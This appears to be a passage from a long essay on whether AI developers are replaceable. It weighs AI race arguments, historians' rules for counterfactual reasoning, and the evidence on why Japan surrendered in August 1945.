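Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race: the United States could lose it, provoke a war or lose control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to strike a nuclear power. But they fear that American talk of a race could push China into one.

Some of their evidence also supports the other side. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome. Both points give reason to doubt that restraint by the United States and China would be enough.

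The three papers recommend agreements, ways of checking compliance and shared safety research. None recommends that one country stop building AI alone. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country could do all this and keep developing AI at a more careful pace. So the papers could be right about racing even if a rival would replace any country that stopped. That possibility matters more in the 2026 dispute over stopping unilaterally.

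### Technologies that people chose not to build

If someone always built whatever was feasible and valuable, few important technologies would be abandoned. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, listed apparent exceptions in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, including human cloning, the genetic modification of people and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Another is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills roughly half a million people a year. American regulators barred human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

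Grace thought genetic modification was a notable case because countries had held back without an explicit agreement, barely pursuing it even though it might make them more competitive. A scientist in China went to prison after editing the genes of human embryos that became babies.

Matthijs Maas, who researches AI law and governance, surveyed the history of such restraint in *Paths Untaken*, also from 2022. His cases include states that explored nuclear weapons and then stopped. Abandoned projects are easy to overlook because they leave no product behind, so lists like these supply some of the cases missing from Potter's sample of inventions.

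But the lists may have a bias of their own. A technology is easy to give up if it offers little, so a list of abandoned technologies could consist mostly of ones nobody badly wanted. Grace acknowledged that some weapons on her list might not be useful. The Soviet decision of 1958 fits this objection well. The Soviet Union could have built many more of its first ICBMs, but they were clumsy and better ones were coming.

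The objection doesn't apply to every case. A strep A vaccine, for example, could have saved a great many lives. The objection can also be circular, because people often judge an abandoned technology by what it achieved, and a technology nobody developed had no chance to achieve much. The first ICBMs would also have looked like a poor investment if development had stopped with them.

But a technology can be valuable to the world without giving a country an advantage over its rivals. A country without a strep A vaccine does not become easier to conquer when its neighbour has one. Genetically modifying children might make a country more competitive, but only after the children grew up, which would give other countries decades to respond. These examples refute the claim that people build everything they can. They are much weaker evidence about a technology that governments expect to decide a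 war, or that companies expect to decide who survives in a market within a few years. The harder tests are weapons that a government gave up, or considered giving up, while a rival could build them, such as biological weapons and the hydrogen bomb.

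## Whether claims about what might have been can be tested

Both sides of the dispute over racing rely on claims about events that have not happened. Amodei describes what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped, and his critics describe what China would do if the United States did not race. Many historians distrust such claims. Levy (2015), a political scientist, quotes some of the objections in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*. In 1933 the philosopher Michael Oakeshott called counterfactual history "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history". E. H. Carr, a historian of the Soviet Union, compared counterfactuals to "parlour games".

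Levy summarizes Carr's complaint as being that counterfactuals are arbitrary, speculative and self-serving. Someone writing a counterfactual picks the moment at which history changes, has no records of what came next, and tends to pick a change that leads to a conclusion they already hold. Richard Evans, who wrote a book against counterfactual history, found that "wishful thinking is everywhere" in it. Aeon (2015) explains that these problems bother professional historians in particular because they judge each other by how well they find and interpret evidence, and there is none from an imagined world.

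Some published counterfactuals deserve the criticism. In 1999 the historian Niall Ferguson suggested that if Britain had stayed out of the First World War for even a few weeks, continental Europe could have become something like today's European Union. Lebow (2000), reviewing Ferguson's work in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, argues that Germany would also have had to defeat both France and Russia, run the continent in a way that benefited other nations, win their acceptance, give up further conquests and become a liberal country. Ferguson gives no argument connecting these steps.

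The replaceability claim is open to the same suspicion, because builders have an interest in believing that someone else would have done the work anyway, and campaigners for a pause have an interest in believing that nobody would.

### Why historians use counterfactuals anyway

The usual reply is that historians who explain events already rely on counterfactuals. *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History* (Reiss 2009) traces the method to a 1905 essay by the sociologist Max Weber. To find out whether something was a cause, a historian imagines it absent or different, then uses general knowledge of how people behave to judge whether the same result would have followed. The political scientist James Fearon added that historians who disagree about which of several causes mattered most end up arguing about which imagined world is more plausible.

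Even Carr did this. As Lebow points out, Carr believed that Stalin hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without him.

The philosopher Nolan (2013) takes a more qualified position in *Why Historians (And Everyone Else) Should Care About Counterfactuals*. He denies that claims about causes and claims about counterfactuals are equivalent because, as with Suzy's rock and the window, something else might have produced the same effect. But historians mostly rely on practised judgement rather than formal models, and in doing so they move naturally between the two kinds of claim. For example, a historian may wonder whether Alexander the Great won the battle of Issus because the Persian king, Darius, fled. The historian can reasonably ask what would have happened if Darius had stayed. If Alexander's men would have killed him a few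 minutes later, his flight probably mattered less.

Nolan also points out that historians have to study the counterfactuals that people in the past believed, including false ones. After Soviet troops withdrew from northern Iran in 1946, American officials believed that Stalin would have kept control there if President Truman had not threatened force. This belief encouraged them to confront the Soviet Union later. The replaceability claim matters to history in the same way, because builders act on it whether or not it is true.

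Reiss accepts Weber's method but thinks it finds something other than causes. For example, some historians credit the Greek naval victory over Persia at Salamis in 480 BC with saving Greek culture. Suppose that if the Athenians had not fought, they would have escaped to Sicily and Greek culture would have flourished there. The battle would still be what actually saved Greek culture, but Weber's method would not count it as a cause, because the culture would have survived without it.

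The method can also make something look like a cause when it was not. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong asked whether a firmer British policy towards Hitler in 1938 would have produced a better result. To make the change realistic, he imagined Winston Churchill or another opponent of appeasement as prime minister instead of Neville Chamberlain. But such a prime minister might also have rearmed Britain faster, and those extra weapons could have changed the result even if the firmer diplomacy achieved nothing.

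Reiss concludes that Weber's method identifies what made a difference, which is usually what historians and policymakers want to know. The builders' defence depends on the distinction between causing an outcome and making a difference to it. Hinton's work was among the causes of modern AI, but he estimates that it made a difference of only a week or two.

### Choosing what to change

Even if historians can't avoid counterfactuals, they need a way to tell good ones from bad. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published the first systematic set of rules in 1996. Lebow thought several of them were too strict and proposed eight of his own, and Levy revised the list again in 2015.

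All three lists begin with clarity. A historian should say exactly what changes, what follows and how one leads to the other. Levy's example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, which set off the crisis that became the First World War. "If the assassination had failed" could mean that the gunman, Gavrilo Princip, missed, that he killed only the archduke's wife, or that nobody tried. Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently in each case. "There would have been no war" could mean no war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, and it could refer to that summer or to the next several years. But a historian can also be too specific. Levy recommends a moderate amount of detail, because every added detail makes the imagined world less likely.

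Under the minimal-rewrite rule, a counterfactual should change as little of real history as possible. If only one thing changes, historians can be more confident that it explains a different result, much as in a controlled experiment. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand is a good candidate because it nearly failed. Lebow notes that one of Princip's accomplices had already missed the archduke that day. Princip got his chance only because the procession took a wrong turn and the archduke's car stopped in front of him. Levy adds that a change is especially suitable when it was more likely beforehand than what actually happened, and most people would have expected this plot to fail.

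By contrast, the claim that there would have been no Cold War if the Soviet Union had been a democracy requires an enormous change to history. Whatever could have made the country democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could say which change prevented the Cold War.

Lebow cares more about whether a counterfactual's changes are realistic than about how many there are. If Cleopatra's nose had been uglier, Mark Antony might not have fallen in love with her and Roman history might have gone differently. The change is tiny, but nothing in the circumstances of the time explains why it would have happened. Several small changes that could easily have happened may make a better counterfactual than a single arbitrary one.

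The reason a leading AI company stops building AI matters a great deal to the replaceability claim, because its rivals would probably respond quite differently to different reasons. If the company stops because it has discovered a serious danger, its rivals have a reason to stop too, provided they believe the warning. If it stops because it has run out of money, its rivals learn nothing about the danger and can hire its engineers.

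Virmajoki (2024) argues in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* that philosophers of history worry too much about how a change would have come about. To find out what difference an event made, we can suppose that it did not happen and that nothing else changed at that moment. Looking for the most plausible route to the change can give the wrong answer. When the reading on a barometer drops, the most plausible reason is a fall in air pressure, which is often followed by a storm. Someone who reasoned from this would conclude that the lower reading causes the storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not produce one.

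Virmajoki's approach is right for isolating the effect of stopping. But a company that stops will have a reason and will probably announce it, and its rivals will react to both. Someone advising the company therefore has to consider the decision it might actually make, including what it would tell others.

Some historians try to limit arbitrary choices by allowing only alternatives that people considered at the time. Ferguson requires written evidence that they did. Lebow objects that this would rule out accidents, illnesses and impulsive acts, as well as anything that people were afraid to write down. Ferguson also breaks his own rule. He argues that a larger German army might have prevented the First World War, but the German chancellor never seriously considered the plan for one.

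Levy's version is more useful because he asks why people neglected an alternative. Imagining that a lost message arrived is a small change, but imagining that leaders chose an option they had dismissed as too expensive or politically ruinous is a large one. Many imagined pauses in AI development are therefore larger changes than they look. A company that has considered stopping and rejected it as ruinous would need different finances, investors or leaders before it stopped.

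When historians imagine a change to the past, their other assumptions must be consistent with it and with each other, a requirement philosophers call cotenability. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown nearly as well without railways, partly because inventors would have developed cars sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that anyone with the technology to build cars could also have built railways.

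The inconsistency can be harder to spot. Lebow considers the claim that Richard Nixon would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 if he had won the 1960 presidential election, which he narrowly lost to John F. Kennedy. This seems reasonable because Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy. But a more hawkish president would probably also have sent American forces to support the failing Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, the Soviet Union would have had no communist Cuba to arm, so Nixon's hawkishness also makes it less likely that the missiles would have been there. Similarly, someone who says that fear of the leader drives a rival's AI programme can't also assume that the programme would keep all its funding after the leader stopped.

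### Following the consequences

A historian who has made a realistic and consistent change to the past still has to work out what would have happened next. There is no evidence from the imagined world, so the historian has to rely on generalisations from the real one. Tetlock and Belkin wanted these generalisations to come from well-established theories and statistics, and to hold up in other cases. Lebow replied that the study of international politics has no generally accepted theories. He asked only that historians state which theories and assumptions they are using, so that readers can judge them.

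Levy takes a position between these. He accepts generalisations that hold only in certain conditions, and allows different ones for different steps. But he agrees with Tetlock and Belkin that a generalisation must have real-world consequences that someone can check. Otherwise a historian could invent one to suit each case.

In practice historians use rough rules, such as that people tend to keep behaving as they have before. At the Munich talks in 1938 the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, threatened to leave if Hitler meant to destroy Czechoslovakia, and Hitler denied that he planned to annex any Czechs. Khong uses this as evidence that Hitler responded to tough talk, and so might have backed down if Britain had been firmer. The episode gives that view some support, but it can't establish on its own how Hitler would have reacted to a threat of war. Levy notes that American football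 analysts, by contrast, can give a team's chance of winning from any point in a game. They have a great many similar games to learn from, while historians of nuclear weapons have only a few countries.

The replaceability claim depends on a generalisation about how rivals behave when a leader stops. One candidate is that they carry on regardless, and another is that they slow down because they were only trying to keep up. Historians can check both against what happened in earlier arms races.

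Predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend, because more events can intervene and even a simple system that behaves regularly in the short run can become impossible to predict in the long run. Fearon would therefore consider only counterfactuals whose results follow closely in time and place. Lebow finds this too restrictive, since small changes sometimes have large effects. Levy allows longer-term counterfactuals if historians admit that such claims are much less certain. The Survey's claim that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 covers less than five months, so in this respect it is easier to assess than a claim about when a second country would have built an atomic bomb from scratch.

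A counterfactual also becomes less probable with each step it depends on, because the probabilities of the steps multiply, as they do for the five parts of the replaceability claim. Lebow illustrates this with a deliberately extravagant claim, that neither the world wars nor the Holocaust would have happened if Mozart had lived to 65. Mozart would have had to develop a new style, other artists to adopt it, and their work to weaken Romanticism and then nationalism. Even if each of five steps had a 50 percent chance, the whole chain would have only about a 3 percent chance.

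The same thing happens with steps that seem quite safe:

| Chance of each step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | After 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 66% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.4% |

If each step in a chain of five has a probability of 80 percent, a historian could defend every step with confidence and still be wrong about the ending two times out of three. For the whole chain to be more likely than not, each step would need a probability of about 87 percent or more.

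Lebow warns that this arithmetic doesn't show the real world was inevitable. Any particular imagined world is improbable, but the real one also came about through a long series of uncertain steps and would have looked just as unlikely beforehand. Historians therefore need to say whether they are predicting one particular world, any world of a certain kind, or any world different from ours.

This distinction partly helps the builder. "Someone else will build it" could come true in many ways, with different builders taking different routes, so showing that one chain of events would have failed doesn't refute it. A prediction that one named rival would finish within a year is easier to refute because it allows fewer routes. But a critic who predicts that nobody would build the technology for twenty years has to rule out every route.

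Even if a change has the expected effect, later events can undo it. Levy uses the term "redirecting counterfactual" for an event that pushes the imagined world back towards real history. In 1965 communist forces in Vietnam attacked an American base at Pleiku, and some historians treat the attack as an important cause of the American escalation. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, disagreed, remarking that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if this one had not come along, another soon would have. Levy notes that the next attack could also have been unexpected, or the United States could have provoked it to justify escalating.

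The replaceability claim is a redirecting counterfactual, in which the leader stops and a rival brings history back to its old course. People expect another streetcar because they know that more are running on the line, and a builder who makes this claim likewise needs a rival that was already on its way. It also matters whether the rival would have come along anyway or would set out only because the leader stopped and left an opening. In the second case, the rival might have to start from nothing, and the delay could be long.

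### Testing one counterfactual against another

Historians can usually find a redirecting event, so they need a way to choose between opposing stories. Levy recommends applying the same rules to both and seeing which does better. He tries this on Lebow's account of 1914. Lebow believes that the world war would probably not have happened without the assassination. He argues that by 1917 Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to drop its plan for a rapid attack on France and adopt a defensive strategy, which would have made later crises less dangerous.

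Levy finds this picture of 1917 plausible, and thinks German leaders would have too. They would then have had a strong reason to fight before it came about, like the one many historians think they had in 1914. To decide between the two accounts, Levy would first ask whether the other conditions that pushed Germany towards war in 1914 would have lasted for two or three more years. Historians can investigate this with evidence about Germany.

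Because the two accounts are compared, neither side can win merely by finding a weakness in the other's. A traditionalist who shows that an early Japanese surrender without the bombs was uncertain still has to show that a longer war was more likely. A builder likewise has to show that a rival would have finished just as soon, not only that a pause could fail.

Documents can sometimes settle whether a claim about what might have been is true, or come close. After the Cuban missile crisis, former Kennedy officials and many scholars maintained that Khrushchev would not have sent the missiles if Kennedy had shown more resolve beforehand. Lebow writes that this claim had no evidence behind it, but became the accepted view and influenced later American policy, including the intervention in Vietnam. Soviet evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev era suggested instead that Khrushchev had overestimated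 Kennedy's resolve. He expected an American invasion of Cuba and sent the missiles in secret because he feared that the US Navy would stop the ships.

The officials' claim about something that didn't happen depended on a factual claim about why Khrushchev acted. *Predicting The Past* (2026) recommends that scholars deliberately use this kind of connection by stating in advance what they expect missing evidence to show if it becomes public, a practice it calls retrodiction. Anyone who says that a rival is racing, or that it isn't, could do the same by stating what the rival's budgets, equipment orders and internal plans would show.

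### Testing whether an outcome was inevitable

A historian can show that one event made a difference by imagining a change to that event alone. A claim that an outcome was inevitable is broader, so testing it means considering other changes too. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, whose definition Virmajoki describes, treats inevitability and contingency as matters of degree. A contingent outcome still has causes, but by her definition it is more sensitive than an inevitable one to its starting conditions and to events along the way.

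In 1919, for example, the astronomer Arthur Eddington photographed stars during a solar eclipse to test Albert Einstein's prediction that gravity bends light. Clouds could have ruined the observation, so it was highly contingent. It would take much more to show that, if they had, nobody would have confirmed the prediction within twenty years.

The test, then, is to change many different things and see how often the outcome stays the same. The historian Paul Schroeder asked what would have had to be different for Europe to avoid the First World War, rather than removing the assassination and following the consequences. He concluded that the necessary changes were too numerous and too difficult to make, so the war was not contingent. Lebow removed a single event and reached the opposite conclusion. They disagree mainly about whether Europe would soon have faced another crisis as dangerous as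 the one in 1914.

Frank Harvey, a political scientist, tested whether the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 depended on George W. Bush being president. Making Al Gore president instead requires only a tiny change, because a few disputed ballots in Florida could have given him the 2000 election. Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion, American intelligence failures and how Gore would probably have dealt with Saddam Hussein and allied leaders. He concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. The conclusion is controversial, but it shows that a small, realistic change can leave a large event in place. Levy concludes more generally that a contingent cause does not always have a contingent effect.

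Harvey's result is evidence that the war did not depend on who was president. It doesn't show that the war was inevitable, since better intelligence or an earlier change of government in Iraq might have prevented it. A historian has to try a fair selection of other changes too, because an outcome can look inevitable if the only changes tried are ones that would not affect it.

A technology might have been built without any one of its scientists, but not without the first government willing to pay for it. A proper test of the replaceability claim would therefore remove individuals, companies and countries in turn. It would also remove the first successful demonstration, from which everyone else learns that the technology is possible. In his history of the Japanese surrender, Tsuyoshi Hasegawa considers removing the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack separately, and the physicist Herbert York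 described several alternative histories of the hydrogen bomb.

The result also depends on how broadly the historian describes the outcome. In a book that Lebow discusses, John Mueller imagined the Cold War without nuclear weapons to find out whether they had kept the peace. Lebow calls this a miracle counterfactual, meaning that it does not try to explain how the imagined world could have come about. Removing nuclear weapons altogether would mean rewriting a century of science and politics, but he thinks small, plausible changes could have altered when countries developed them. So a historian can consistently believe that somebody would eventually have built nuclear weapons and that the United States' decision to build them in the 1940s made a large difference.

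### How well people judge what might have been

All of these tests rely on human judgement, which has known biases. One is hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something turned out have trouble remembering that they were ever unsure about it, and come to believe that the outcome was more likely all along. Lebow sees this bias among his colleagues. None of the leading theories of international relations had predicted a peaceful end to the Cold War, but afterwards several scholars declared that, by their theories, it had been almost inevitable. For the same reason, people who live in a world with atomic bombs and chatbots may find it hard to believe that either could have come much later.

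Imagining alternatives in detail can reduce this bias. Lebow and Tetlock tested the effect on foreign policy experts in experiments published in 2001. They asked one group how inevitable the course of the Cuban missile crisis had been. A second group first read descriptions of three points at which the crisis could have gone differently. A third group also read three arguments for why each of those alternatives was plausible. The more the experts had read about the alternatives, the more contingent they judged the crisis to be.

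In another part of the research, experts estimated when some kind of peaceful ending to the crisis became inevitable and when every more violent ending became impossible. The correct answers must be the same, because a peaceful ending becomes inevitable exactly when all the violent ones become impossible. But the experts systematically judged the crisis to have been considerably more open when they considered the violent alternatives.

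These experiments show that experts can be inconsistent, but not which of their answers is closer to the truth. Lebow acknowledges that the remedy uses one bias to reduce another, since people overestimate the likelihood of anything they can picture vividly. In an earlier experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues gave people stories about what might happen to patients after therapy. Readers judged those outcomes more likely than people who hadn't read the stories did, even after learning that the stories were hypothetical. Nolan therefore warns that counterfactual thinking could also make people see too much contingency. A vivid description of either a rival racing ahead or a successful pause may make that outcome seem more likely than it is.

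Experts' theories also influence how they judge counterfactuals. In a survey of specialists in international relations, those who most valued general theories were the most dismissive of plausible counterfactuals and the most likely to argue that later events would have put history back on course. They may have been right, since a good theory could explain why an outcome would survive many changes. But the survey suggests that someone who already believes technology follows a fixed path will find it easy to think of a replacement builder, whether or not there is evidence of one.

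Researchers can measure the accuracy of such judgements only in cases where they can find out the right answer. In 2017 IARPA, an agency that funds research for the American intelligence services, invited proposals for a programme called FOCUS. Intelligence agencies often review their failures and conclude that a different method would have prevented them. They then draw lessons from these counterfactual conclusions, according to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*. IARPA also said that nobody had done systematic research on how to improve this kind of reasoning, and that studies in several fields had found best practices based on experience to be generally ineffective. If so, nobody had properly tested whether rules like Levy's make people more accurate. Lebow claimed only that his own rules would help to weed out poor counterfactuals, and said that they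 could not prove a good one true.

Researchers can't rerun history, but they can restart a simulation from the same position, change one thing, and check what would have happened. FOCUS therefore used complex simulations. Hundreds of people predicted what would happen in them, and the researchers used the results to evaluate methods of counterfactual forecasting.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) have since built a similar test for AI systems, *ForecastBench-Sim*, on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players develop rival civilisations. The forecaster reads a report on the state of a game and answers questions about its future. The game then continues, and the benchmark scores the answers. For questions about causes, the benchmark can create two worlds, one with a particular intervention and one without.

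Tests like these can show whether a forecaster exaggerates the effects of a change or overlooks events that would cancel them out. Running the same position many times would also show how often an outcome recurs, which is very close to Ben-Menahem's definition of inevitability. But the designers of a game decide what can happen in it and how its players behave, so a method that scores well there may still fail when the result depends on how a few frightened ministers respond to unprecedented news.

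## What made Japan surrender in August 1945

No document shows why Japan surrendered, whereas Soviet evidence eventually showed why Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba. The Japanese government burned many of its records before the occupation began. Hiroshima and the Soviet attack also came less than three days apart, so historians have trouble separating their effects. The historians Sadao Asada and Richard Frank argue that the bomb did more to bring about the surrender, while Hasegawa (2007) argues in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* that the Soviet attack did. Both sides draw on many of the same diaries, telegrams and memoirs, and disagree mostly about how much weight to give each one.

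### Who decided, and what they wanted to keep

Eight men decided whether Japan would surrender, according to the historian Robert Butow, whose count Frank uses in *Racing the Enemy Roundtable, Frank on Hasegawa*. Six of them made up the Supreme War Council: Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki, Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo, Army Minister Korechika Anami, Navy Minister Mitsumasa Yonai, Army Chief of Staff Yoshijiro Umezu and Navy Chief of Staff Soemu Toyoda. The other two were Emperor Hirohito and his closest adviser, Koichi Kido. The council had to be unanimous before it could ask for the emperor's approval, as Hasegawa explained in an interview with Yamaguchi (2019), *What role did the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*.

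All of them insisted on preserving the *kokutai*, or "national polity", which had the emperor at its centre, but they disagreed about what that required. Togo would have settled for a constitutional monarchy. Most of the others wanted to keep much more of the old order, and especially to avoid an occupation. The government still had not agreed on the terms it would accept when the bomb fell on Hiroshima.

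Japan's government had two plans for getting better terms. Togo and the rest of the "peace party" hoped the Soviet Union, still neutral, would mediate. In July they asked Moscow to receive Prince Fumimaro Konoe, a former prime minister, as the emperor's envoy. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda relied on Ketsu Go, a plan to inflict such heavy losses on the first American invasion force that the United States would negotiate.

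Wilson (2007), in *The Winning Weapon?*, argues that both plans could still have worked after Hiroshima, but that the Soviet attack ended both at once because the Soviet Union could no longer mediate and Japan could not fight a decisive battle against two invaders. Much of the case for the Soviet attack as the main cause depends on this reasoning. It explains why the attack should have changed the leaders' minds, but historians still need evidence that it did.

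### From Hiroshima to the broadcast

The cabinet met in Tokyo on 7 August, after President Truman had announced that the weapon was an atomic bomb. The army doubted the announcement. The ministers agreed to wait for a team of investigators and to protest through the Red Cross. That afternoon Togo telegraphed Naotake Sato, the ambassador in Moscow, to press for an answer about Konoe.

Togo saw the emperor on the morning of 8 August. That evening a report on the bomb by the physicist Yoshio Nishina reached the prime minister's office, and Suzuki told his cabinet secretary, Hisatsune Sakomizu, to arrange meetings of the council and the cabinet for the next day. In Moscow, Sato went to see the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, expecting to hear about Konoe, but Molotov handed him a declaration of war. Less than an hour later Soviet tanks entered Manchuria. Sato's telegram reporting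 this never left Moscow, so Tokyo learned of the attack from a news agency at about 4 a.m. on 9 August.

The council met at 10:30 that morning, and news of the Nagasaki bomb arrived during the discussion. The members were now considering the Potsdam terms, but they split over what to ask for in return. One group wanted only a guarantee that the imperial house would survive. The other also demanded no occupation and that Japan disarm its own forces and hold its own war crimes trials.

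At 1:30 p.m. Suzuki told Kido that the council wanted all four conditions, and Kido at first approved. Konoe and Mamoru Shigemitsu, a former foreign minister, worked to change his mind. Kido went to the emperor at 4:35, and by 5:20 he could report that Hirohito supported a single condition. Hasegawa and Frank both consider this conversation crucial, but neither knows what Kido and the emperor said.

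The council and the cabinet remained deadlocked, so shortly before midnight Suzuki took the question to a conference with the emperor. In the early hours of 10 August, Hirohito supported surrendering with one condition. But Baron Kiichiro Hiranuma, an elder statesman, had enlarged that condition into a demand that the emperor keep his prerogatives as sovereign, which included command of the armed forces. The United States refused, and its reply divided the Japanese leaders again. Even Suzuki and Togo wavered until lower-ranking officials helped to arrange a second conference. There, on 14 August, Hirohito accepted the Allied terms unconditionally. Army officers attempted a coup that night but failed, and Japanese radio broadcast Hirohito's announcement the next day.

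### Whether Hiroshima had already changed the policy

Asada and Frank date the turn towards surrender to 7 and 8 August. If they are right, the Soviet attack, which came later, can't have caused it.

Some historians argue that at the cabinet meeting of 7 August, Togo proposed accepting the Potsdam terms because of the new weapon. Hasegawa traced this claim to a single witness, Sakomizu, whom the Americans interrogated after the war. Togo did not mention such a proposal in his memoir. When an interviewer asked him about it, he said that he had reported the American broadcasts, which threatened more atomic bombs unless Japan made peace.

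Asada, reviewing Hasegawa's *Racing the Enemy*, cited a statement in the Foreign Ministry's published collection of documents on the end of the war. Hasegawa objected in *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada* that the statement is a comment by the editor, Ken Kurihara, and that no document in the chapter supports it. Asada answered that he trusted Kurihara, who had presumably had access to Togo. Kurihara may have been right, but his comment offers no evidence that other historians can check.

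Kido later recalled that on 7 August the emperor told him Japan must end the war quickly, whatever happened to the emperor himself. Historians generally prefer a record made at the time to a later recollection, but Kido's diary for that day records only that the emperor gave his views and asked questions during an unusually long audience. It doesn't record what the views were, so it can't confirm Kido's later account.

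Kido also had a motive to embellish his account. Hasegawa argues that Kido was creating a legend of a selfless emperor who saved his people. But on 30 July, Hirohito was worried about the safety of the sacred treasures that symbolised his dynasty.

Historians rely on Togo's memoir for his meeting with the emperor on 8 August. According to Togo, Hirohito said the new weapon made it harder and harder to go on fighting, and that Japan should seize the opportunity to end the war by "bargaining for more favorable conditions". When Asada quoted this in English, he added "with the Allied powers" in brackets after "bargaining", but the Japanese version of his article does not include those words. Hasegawa objects that on 8 August Japan was bargaining only with the Soviet Union. Hirohito may therefore have wanted a quick end to the war and still expected to reach it through Moscow. Togo told an interviewer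 that he had suggested accepting the Potsdam terms that day, but he became evasive when the interviewer tried to establish that he and the emperor had decided to do so.

Hasegawa's best evidence is the telegram Togo sent to Sato at 3:40 p.m. on 7 August. "We must know the Soviets' attitude immediately," Togo wrote. He wanted an answer, and he had no reason to mislead his own ambassador about the policy. More than a day after Hiroshima, then, he was still seeking Soviet mediation. The telegram can't show what he thought on the evening of 8 August, after he had talked to the emperor and Nishina had reported.

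Sakomizu's two memoirs conflict over what happened that night. Asada uses the 1973 memoir, in which Suzuki telephones late at night to say that he will give his views on ending the war at the next day's council, now that they know the weapon was an atomic bomb. But Sakomizu also writes that he had been preparing Suzuki's statement since the evening, and that the news agency rang about the Soviet attack around 1 a.m.

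In his 1964 memoir, Sakomizu finishes arranging the meetings at 2 a.m., goes to bed thinking about Sato's talk with Molotov, and gets the call at 3. The journalist who called him remembered it as 4 a.m. Hasegawa prefers this earlier memoir because its sequence makes sense and is closer to the journalist's account. In this version Sakomizu was still thinking about Moscow, and Hasegawa thinks Suzuki probably was too.

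In both memoirs, however, Suzuki responded to the news about the bomb by planning a discussion of how to end the war, before he knew of the Soviet attack. So the correction weakens Asada's claim that Suzuki had made up his mind to surrender, but there is still good evidence that Hiroshima had made him want a decision.

### Whether the leaders acted as if Hiroshima was a crisis

Because many of the recollections are doubtful, Wilson compares what the leaders did after each event. The council did not meet until three days after Hiroshima, but it met about six hours after news of the Soviet attack reached Tokyo. For comparison, President Kennedy convened a new committee within two hours and forty-five minutes of learning about the missiles in Cuba. Hirohito asked for more details after Hiroshima, but after the Soviet attack he immediately told Kido to talk to Suzuki about ending the war.

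Actions are harder to invent afterwards than feelings, but they can have several explanations. For example, Sakomizu could not arrange the council meeting earlier than the morning of 9 August because some military leaders had other commitments. Asada calls that delay "criminal", and Hasegawa thinks it shows how little urgency they felt.

Hasegawa also notes that the council needed a new summons after the Soviet attack, though he accepts that the existing arrangements made it easier to meet quickly. Those arrangements followed from Hiroshima, so the bomb explains some of the speed that Wilson attributes to the Soviet attack. The leaders did not treat the bomb as an emergency on 7 August, but nobody can observe what they would have done on 9 August if they had met to discuss the bomb alone.

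Wilson's other evidence is a diary entry by Admiral Sokichi Takagi, who talked with Yonai on 8 August. They discussed Suzuki's failings, a coming 10 percent cut in Tokyo's rice ration and the lack of news from Moscow, and mentioned Hiroshima only in passing. Wilson concludes that the bomb was one item in a list of bad news. But Takagi remarked that conditions at home had been getting worse, "especially after Hiroshima", and fear of unrest was Yonai's main reason for wanting peace. The bomb could have influenced Yonai by adding to that fear, even if the weapon itself did not much impress him.

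### Whether the army gave up its plan

The army had more power than the peace party to keep the war going, so historians also need to explain why the army stopped fighting. Asada argues that the Soviet attack could not have shocked the army much because the army expected it. Hasegawa found that the General Staff was divided over how soon the attack would come. In July it judged an attack unlikely in 1945, but advised extreme vigilance in August and September. In late July, Colonel Suenari Shiraki warned that the attack could come as early as 10 August. Colonel Suetaka Tanemura, who wanted to keep the Soviet Union neutral, replied that Stalin was "not so stupid" as to attack so soon, and his view prevailed.

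Torashiro Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, recorded his reactions to both the Hiroshima bomb and the Soviet attack in his diary. On 7 August he wrote that the reports from Hiroshima had seriously disturbed him, using the word *shigeki* ("stimulus") rather than *shogeki* ("shock"). On 9 August he wrote, "The Soviets have finally risen!" and admitted that he had misjudged them. Hasegawa reasonably concludes that the Soviet attack shook Kawabe more than the bomb did.

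But Frank separates how shocked a man was from what he then wanted to do. In both entries Kawabe resolved to fight on, and after the Soviet attack he proposed martial law and a military dictatorship. At the conference that night, Umezu told the emperor that the Soviet attack was a disadvantage but did not make unconditional surrender necessary. Frank takes this from a memorandum by someone who was in the room. Umezu's statement is a serious problem for Wilson, who writes that nobody would have believed Japan could fight a decisive battle against two opponents at once.

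Umezu had some military grounds for saying so. The Soviet army was big enough to overrun Manchuria, but it couldn't invade the area around Tokyo because it had very few ships in the Pacific that could land tanks and heavy guns. Hasegawa replies that the northern island of Hokkaido was much more exposed. Japan had scattered 114,000 troops across it and prepared nothing at Rumoi, where the Soviet forces planned to land. He quotes Frank's own earlier judgement that a Soviet invasion there had a very good chance of succeeding.

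After the war several officers gave the Soviet attack more weight than the bomb, including Toyoda, who said in 1949 that the attack had done more to hasten the surrender. Frank distrusts such statements because the officers made them years later. He prefers Suzuki's statement to the Americans in December 1945 that the council had planned to fight at the landing beaches until the atomic bomb convinced it that the United States no longer needed to land.

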